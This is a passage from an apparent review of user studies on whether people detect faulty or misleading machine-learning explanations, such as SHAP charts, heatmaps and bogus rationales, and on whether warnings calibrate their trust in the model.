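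| Only repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Wrong | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

Everyone had access to a tutorial that explained the values, but a common mistake was to think the score was the model's prediction or the person's actual outcome. Someone who believes this can still pick out the longest bar, but has no reason to check additivity and may read a bar of zero as a prediction of zero.

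People who used the GAM read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, felt more confident that they understood them and reported less mental effort. With the wrong labels, they were also less confident in the model than SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues count this in favour of GAMs. The models differed as well as the charts, because SHAP would have taken too long to explain the GAM, but both models were about 90% accurate. Three of the paper's authors also helped to create InterpretML. They had committed to the main comparisons in advance, which limits the room for bias, but a replication by people with no stake in either tool would be useful.

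People who had used machine learning for longer, and who used more of it in their jobs, read the charts somewhat more accurately. Those with longer experience also tended to give lower ratings for deployment. The paper describes experience as strongly related to lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations were −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. Some participants didn't fit the pattern. One with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while one with four years' experience looked at relabelled charts and saw nothing wrong.

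### Making people look harder

Interactive tools might slow down people who accept charts too quickly. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested this with 119 practitioners. They reused the census data, with the altered ages and the two education columns, and asked five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had no ready-made explanations. Two had fixed charts, one from a GAM and the other from SHAP. The last two had interactive tools, Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard and Google's What-If Tool, which let users filter the data, compare cases and edit a person's details to see how the prediction changes.

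| Group | Minutes on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 59% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 44% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 42% |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 4.5 | 3.2 | 41% |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 42% |

The interactive tools took more effort to use than the fixed charts, but participants didn't spend longer on the questions or answer them more accurately. Some found the tools stressful or burdensome, and one complained of too many colours, words and switches. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will test explanations once they are able to. The What-If Tool may still have helped with one of the five questions, which asked what change would alter a prediction, because it makes it easy to edit an entry and run the model again. Accuracy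 was measured across all five questions together, so an improvement on that one could have been missed.

Kaur and colleagues explain the results with *bounded rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time and attention and so settle for an answer that seems good enough. People can get such an answer from a clear chart almost immediately. Those without a clear chart had to read documentation and write code, which kept them engaged for longer.

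That group still had some explanations. Its notebook included code for ranking the features and calculating partial dependence values as raw numbers, and one hint showed a chart of a single prediction. The experiment therefore compares ready-made charts with explanations that people had to put together themselves. Part of the difference in time arose because writing code is slow. The difference in accuracy was a little less than one question out of five.

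The design of the questions may have widened the gap. Each question offered one wrong answer that looked right at a glance on the charts, which would mainly tempt people who had the charts. This can't account for the whole gap, because chart users also chose more of the wrong answers that neither the charts nor common sense suggested. These made up 6% of answers in the group without ready-made explanations and between 10% and 19% in the other groups.

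In this study, experience was not measurably related to how much time or effort people spent, or to their overall accuracy. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were slightly less likely to choose the wrong answer that looked right at a glance, but experience accounted for only about 9% of the variation in those mistakes.

People with more correct answers tended to be less confident in them and more likely to think the data contained errors. Kaur and colleagues suggest that designers should deliberately keep some friction and uncertainty in their tools. The correlations are weak support for this suggestion, though it may be a good one. The group without ready-made explanations was both more accurate and more cautious than the others, which would produce this pattern across the whole sample even if doubt didn't help anyone within a group.

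### Experts and novices

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) compared 12 experts with 11 novices. They asked each person to think aloud while using SHAP to explore a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, in sessions of a little over an hour. At the end, each person answered ten multiple-choice questions with the charts still available. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and both groups were about equally confident.

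The researchers attributed this to differences in working style. Novices read each SHAP chart closely, asked what the colours and axes meant, and went back to the charts before answering. Experts started from their own ideas about the data. They typically studied one chart of each kind, skimmed the rest and sometimes wrote their own code instead. Many experts distrusted SHAP because they couldn't tell how it calculated its values. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, which is a reasonable question because LIME's values usually are slopes.

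Novices tended to treat SHAP as the truth about the data, and sometimes misread it even when they paid close attention. One wrongly recalled from a chart that men had been more likely to survive, and used this to make sense of another prediction. Experts saw accurate charts with signs that the model had learned too much from a few unusual passengers, and several took this as a reason to distrust SHAP. Only two realised that the problem lay in the data or the model and that SHAP had helped to reveal it. The experts who distrusted SHAP were judging the model and the explanation together, as were people in the 2020 survey who became less confident in the model after seeing false charts.

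These results don't show whether novices or experts are better at using SHAP. The group averages differ by two-thirds of a question. Given how much scores varied within each group, a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices'. Naqvi and colleagues designed the study to describe how people work, and 23 participants are enough for that but too few to rank the two groups.

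The groups may also not have been very different. The researchers classified people as experts if they scored 67% or more on a test of AI knowledge, then reclassified those whose interviews suggested otherwise. They describe reclassification as rare, but seven of the 11 novices had scored above the cutoff, one of them as high as the best expert, and one expert had scored only 45%. Interviews may well be a better guide to expertise than a test. Still, nobody in the study was older than 30, and some of the experts had worked for only five or six months, so the study provides little evidence about people with ten or twenty years of practice.

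The questions also suited the novices' approach. They asked people to read charts, compare passengers and work out what a small change would do. All the SHAP charts were genuine, so somebody who believed every chart without question could have scored 100%. Nobody has run the study with relabelled charts, but in that version the same habit would probably lead to confident wrong answers, and the experts' habit of checking with their own code might help.

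### From the notebook to the job

These studies give fairly consistent evidence that many practitioners misread charts or accept them too quickly. Only the 2020 survey tested whether practitioners can detect a false explanation, and its conditions made detection difficult. It showed people false charts but gave them no model to run. The other experiments provided models but only accurate charts, so none of the studies tested whether people can detect a false explanation when they have the working model behind it.

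The participants were volunteers who answered an advertisement or knew someone involved, so they may not be typical. Naqvi and colleagues discarded their first round of recruits from public forums because most knew less than their test scores implied and used generative AI during the sessions. The other surveys also drew participants partly from social media and offered less opportunity to check who was answering.

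Participants in the 2020 exercise were also unfamiliar with the census records, rating their familiarity at 2 out of 7. A lender's own analyst would probably know that federal employees shouldn't appear under three names, and could ask a colleague about the spike at 38. Participants had about an hour at most, received a gift card or similar payment, and nobody would lose a loan because of their answers. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that people might look harder with more at stake. But analysts also face deadlines at work, and may be reluctant to find fault with a model they built themselves.

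*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) studied analysts in a setting meant to resemble fast, high-stakes work in fields such as finance and healthcare. Across 3,735 interactions between people and an AI system, explanations based on Shapley values didn't improve the analysts' performance but consistently raised their confidence. This agrees with the smaller studies and makes it harder to attribute their results to the artificial tasks alone.

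User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a tool helps people find errors. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave ten novices and ten experts partial dependence plots, KernelSHAP and another feature ranking, and measured how usable and satisfying the participants found them. In the 2024 experiment, people who rated their tools as more usable put in less effort and asked for fewer hints. A company that chooses the explanation software its data scientists like most may therefore choose the charts they check least.

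## Do people without data-science training notice wrong explanations and biased models?

Most people who receive an explanation, such as loan officers or patients, can't run the model to see how changing an entry affects its prediction. Researchers can still test whether these people learned anything true about the model from the explanation. In *forward simulation*, people study a model's explanations and then predict its hidden output for new cases. Someone who correctly predicts that the toy lender will give a new applicant 40 points has probably learned something about how it scores people, even if they can't put it into words.

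### Partly wrong heatmaps

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues used forward simulation to measure how much harm a partly wrong explanation does. They recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree and about a third reporting a technical background. Each person looked at jagged line charts and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B.

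The researchers had added a peak to every Class A line and a dip to every Class B line, at a random place among natural ups and downs of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the stretch that the AI supposedly used but didn't show whether it contained a peak or a dip, so participants had to inspect it and work out the rule themselves. They practised on 20 charts, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

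One group saw correctly placed heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlight sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the stretch that mattered. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | People | Average accuracy | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
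| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. At 85%, average accuracy was 6.6 points lower than with correct heatmaps, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Going from 70% to 55% made no detectable difference, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

Baer and colleagues think this points to a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which explanations stop helping. A steady decline is a simpler account and fits the data about equally well. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points in the first step and 8.1 in the second. After the second step, accuracy was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had almost no room to fall further.

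The harm from such small shifts is surprising, because at 70% correctness the highlight still covered 21 of the 30 points on the line that mattered. The damage may have happened while people were learning the rule. The group with correct heatmaps was reliably above chance by the seventh practice chart, while the other groups' averages never clearly rose above chance.

With correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the test charts right, while many others stayed near chance. Correct explanations therefore helped some people and barely helped others, and the researchers don't know why. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighting when asked what the AI used, and may never have realised they should look at the line underneath.

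The closest evidence from Baer and colleagues is how participants rated the heatmaps, since they weren't asked whether the heatmaps were wrong. With correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% agreed, although these groups predicted hardly better than chance. People who gave correct heatmaps higher ratings also tended to predict better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, the correlations were mostly close to zero, including in the 85% group, where some people still predicted well. User surveys about explanations would therefore be least informative when the explanations are faulty.

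Some people also predicted well without identifying the rule. Of the 23 people who did best with correct heatmaps, 12 named the correct rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some of them may have learned to respond to a shape without being able to describe it.

The researchers generated the charts, answers and heatmap highlights themselves, without SHAP or any AI. This let them set the correctness exactly, but "85% correct" isn't a score that any explanation software reports. A table of attributions can also contain other errors, such as the wrong sign for a feature. Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a bad one is worse than none.

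Results are less clear in studies that use real explanation methods. Baer and colleagues describe one in which Colin and colleagues used forward simulation with several kinds of image. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between a method's score on automated faithfulness measures and how well people predicted the model's output. The methods also differed in how complicated their pictures looked, which may have hidden an effect of faithfulness.

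### Wrong reasons for right answers

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) tested how deliberately wrong explanations affect people's performance on a task done with an AI's help. They asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and could change their minds. Some got explanations in words and others got example pictures. Everybody saw both correct and incorrect explanations, and an incorrect one could accompany a correct answer. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the incorrect explanations lowered people's accuracy, particularly among non-experts.

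The harm from a wrong explanation can continue after people stop using the AI. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings by architectural style. They compared no help, the AI's answer alone, the answer with a correct explanation, and the answer with an incorrect explanation. The incorrect explanations came with correct answers, so a participant who copied the AI would still have answered correctly.

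People who received wrong explanations nevertheless did worse, both while working with the AI and when they later classified buildings alone. They also described flawed ways of telling the styles apart. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect. Similarly, a trainee loan officer who used a good model with false explanations might approve the right applicants for months and still learn the wrong rules.

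Cabitza, Natali and their colleagues (2024) also paired accurate advice with misleading explanations, this time for logic puzzles. The explanations influenced people even though the advice was right. The researchers call this an "XAI (explainable AI) halo effect".

These experiments are strong evidence that false reasons can mislead people, but the reasons were wrong about the bird, the building or the puzzle. Spotting such an error is different from spotting that an explanation is unfaithful to the model. A birdwatcher who sees a grey breast in the photograph can reject an explanation that mentions a red one without knowing anything about the AI. But if the bird does have a red breast and the model relied on the branch behind it, the explanation is false and the birdwatcher will probably accept it.

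### Bogus reasons for Eurovision winners

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that sounded plausible but had no connection to how the AI reached its answers. They gave 80 people the lyrics and a 20-second clip of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries and asked whether each song had come first or last. Participants then saw an AI's answers and could revise their own. The AI was fake, and the researchers set it to be right half the time.

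Half the participants also saw an explanation for each answer. The researchers produced these by picking a random part of the lyrics and asking ChatGPT to explain the prediction as though that part had mattered most. In one explanation, ChatGPT interpreted a line in which the singer fears it is already too late as showing determination and perseverance, and gave this as the reason for predicting a win.

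Seven of the 40 people with bogus explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 without explanations. A difference of three people could easily be chance, although it seems to contradict the studies of birds and buildings. More clearly, both groups rarely followed the AI, switching on average only 8% of the time when it disagreed with them. The group with explanations had been more accurate before seeing the AI's answers (70% compared with 63%) and had taken longer over its choices, so it may have had less reason to switch.

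Participants don't seem to have realized that the explanations were wrong. Of the 23 who commented on how plausible they were, only two called them implausible. Five found them plausible but thought the AI had too little information to do well. Nobody pointed out that some explanations included praise for the singer's delivery or the tempo, although the researchers had told participants that the AI used only the artist, country and lyrics. One person noticed that the explanations contradicted one another. Looking for such contradictions is a good check that needs no access to the model.

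The group with explanations also reported slightly more trust in the AI, even though fewer of its members had acted on the advice. Only 31 people in total completed that questionnaire, so this is weak evidence.

### Does knowing the task protect people?

Prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference between these results. Most of the Eurovision participants watched the contest at least sometimes, and more than half recognised at least one song. They were right about two-thirds of the time on their own, while the AI was right half the time, so they did well to ignore it. The non-experts in the bird study had less relevant knowledge. Baer and colleagues designed their charts so that participants had none, and those shown poor heatmaps did little better than chance.

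The bird study is the most direct comparison, because experts and non-experts did the same task with the same kinds of explanation. Experts may differ from non-experts in other ways, such as how carefully they look. In *Imperfections of XAI*, also with 136 participants, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) found that people's cognitive styles affected their decisions too.

Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable. Spillner and colleagues compared bogus explanations with no explanations, and their AI was no more accurate than a coin flip. In the building study, the AI's answers were correct, so following them was right. Spillner and colleagues also suggest that people may stick to an answer once they have committed to it. That can't be the full explanation, since participants in the bird study also answered first.

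Knowledge seems to help people reject a bad answer or a false statement about something they can see, but there is little sign that it helps them notice when an explanation doesn't match the model. The Eurovision participants knew enough to overrule the AI, but most still found its invented reasons plausible. An experienced loan officer might also reject a faithful report that the toy lender penalizes collateral on small loans.

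### Misreading a correct explanation

People can also draw wrong conclusions from accurate attributions. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied this with a table much like the ones SHAP users export. It showed 16 loan requests and each applicant's predicted risk of default. Cells were red if the entry raised the risk and blue if it lowered it, with darker shades for larger attributions. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%. Participants could load more applicants, or invent one and see the prediction.

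The researchers tested 107 people online and another 40 in video calls with a moderator. Most said they had no practical knowledge of AI. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

| Stage | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | Skipped |
| After exploring the SHAP table | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
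| After a test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people placed a new applicant in one of five risk bands, and in the other two they picked the most or least risky of three applicants. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the moderated group 2.85, while guessing would give 1.86. People therefore learned something from the session, but not much. By the end, the online group rated its understanding lower than it had before seeing any explanations.

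Chromik and colleagues see this as an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand something complex until they have to explain or use it. The moderated group fits this well, because its ratings fell once people had to write an explanation. The online group's ratings hardly changed until people saw their scores. Almost anybody would rate themselves lower after learning they got three out of eight, so part of that drop may be an ordinary reaction to a bad mark. The experiment had no group that took the test without seeing SHAP values, so it can't show whether the table improved people's scores or made them more overconfident.

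The mistake is easy to make with Shapley values. Someone who sees "large loan: +10" for one of the toy lender's applicants might expect a large loan to help the next applicant too, but the sign depends on collateral. A person has to compare many rows to find such an interaction, and the online participants spent an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the table.

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four types of explanation for models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. The models were simple enough to read, so the researchers could be sure that the explanations were faithful and any misunderstanding came from the reader.

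For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether the first statement was true or false. The second statement was unrelated to the explanation, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer".

| Explanation | What it shows | What the second statement was about | Correct on the first statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A map of the model's predictions as two features vary | How those two features change one person's prediction | How important the two features are | 85% |
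| A bar chart of feature importance | How important each feature is overall | How a feature affects a prediction | 68% |
| A counterfactual, such as "with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30, your risk would have been low" | A change that would alter the prediction | How important the listed features are | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or a decision tree | How the model makes predictions | The combined effect of features | 50% |

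People did much worse on the second statement. Even for counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognised that the explanation didn't show whether it was true, and guessing among the three options would give 33%. For the importance chart, one such statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The chart shows how important each feature is but not the direction of its effect, so readers had to supply the direction. Readers of a SHAP bar chart can make the same mistake, because averaging absolute values removes the signs.

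Participants who made these unsupported inferences were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are easier to over-interpret, because people read the map and the bar chart best but were more likely to misuse them than the counterfactual. Four explanations are too few to establish a general pattern, and each had its own questions, which may not have been equally hard. Some people may avoid "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. Still, a short note beside a bar chart saying that it doesn't show direction would be easy to add.

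### Catching a wrong prediction

Users want more from an explanation than an understanding of the model. A fraud investigator who receives an alert mainly wants to know whether it is a false alarm. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps with this. They cite an earlier experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which Shapley explanations significantly improved forward simulation, which gave some reason to expect that SHAP would help.

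Their 159 participants weren't complete beginners. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates from an introductory machine-learning course judged whether a model with five features had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. Each of ten cases appeared twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with SHAP values as well. Participants were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. SHAP also didn't change how much mental effort participants reported.

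The students' written reflections suggest why SHAP helped so little. When the attributions looked sensible, groups took this as evidence that the prediction was correct. When the attributions looked odd, they typically adjusted the model's confidence score to compensate. One group, for example, decided that a low score was too low because a positive capital gain had reduced it, which made no sense to them. The students were again judging by plausibility, which works only if the model's wrong predictions have odd attributions. A model can also be wrong when its attributions look sensible, for example when a well-educated person in a professional job earns very little.

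The second experiment involved 57 people, mostly graduate students, and a model that predicted school mathematics grades from 13 features. Again there was no significant difference in accuracy or effort, though the result was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. Attributions can evidently draw attention to a feature without improving people's judgement. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw SHAP values mentioned absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't.

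Students guessing strangers' incomes may not behave like investigators who know their customers. In the first experiment, people had also answered each case before they saw the SHAP values, and may have been reluctant to change their minds. But Weerts and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which seeing a model's internals made people worse at detecting its mistakes in unusual cases.

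### A discriminatory model with impressive charts

A model can also be unacceptable even when most of its predictions are correct. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built one from the records of about 20,000 American law graduates. It predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass, without using grades, test scores or class rank.

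The researchers showed this model to 83 people online. Each person judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. Everyone saw the candidate's details, the model's prediction and a note saying the model came from a prestigious university. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of how the candidate compared with others and short profiles of three similar candidates.

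Everything on the screen was true, but the researchers had chosen it carefully. Predicting a pass for everybody would be right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% was less impressive than it sounded. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model would fail every Black man.

People who saw the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. Following the model accounted for 89.3% of their errors in judging candidates, compared with 75.3% for the other groups. They also reported more trust in the model than the group that saw the least.

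The effect on perceived fairness was less consistent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness across races 3.9, and both other groups rated it 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the group with the least information mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Only three people in the experiment came close to identifying what the model used, and none got it fully right.

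The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people. The fullest display also added several things at once, so it's unclear which one persuaded people. Detecting the rule from eight predictions would have been hard for anyone, so the participants' failure to describe it is less troubling than the fact that irrelevant charts made them follow it more.

The display didn't include feature attributions, and Correll and colleagues left out feature importance on purpose. SHAP should easily expose this model's bias, because exact marginal Shapley values would give grades, test scores and class rank zero for every candidate and assign all the attribution to race and gender. The experiment therefore shows how readily people accept a display that omits the one chart they need, not that SHAP charts hide discrimination. A user who receives a long report should first look for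 which features the model uses.

### Does it help to state a model's limits?

If people trust charts too easily, one remedy is to tell them when the model is likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people from the United Kingdom and an AI that looks for skin cancer. They studied *trust calibration*, or how closely people's trust matches the system's real performance, so lower trust would not count as an improvement if the system deserved more.

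Each participant evaluated 15 predictions. For every skin lesion, they saw a photograph, scores for the likelihood of melanoma and the reliability of the prediction, and a heatmap of the pixels that mattered. They rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The best 10% of accuracy estimates earned a small bonus.

Before they started, participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three had two example predictions each, which were both confident, both uncertain, or one of each. The last had one of each and also warned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer even though the lesion was the same.

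Examples without the warning made little difference, whether they were flattering or unflattering. The warning had some effect, but not consistently. Ventura and colleagues assessed calibration by comparing people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. Calibration differed between people who got the warning and people who got no examples on three of the six measures for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Differences on a general questionnaire about trust in the system disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been at the start.

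The set of 15 cases that people saw accounted for around 30% of the variation in calibration for the case-by-case ratings, compared with about 3% for the introductions. Ventura and colleagues think participants picked up on how well the AI was doing in their set. The effect may also be partly arithmetic, since someone who rates every prediction at 70 is better calibrated on a set where 70% of the predictions are correct than on one where 50% are, even if they noticed nothing. The cases explained only about 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

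Participants' calibration also didn't improve as they worked through the cases, but the researchers never told them which predictions were correct. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if people could compare the AI's answers with biopsy results. Ratings of trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93. Most people apparently gave much the same answer to all three questions, so it is hard to know which rating the warning affected.
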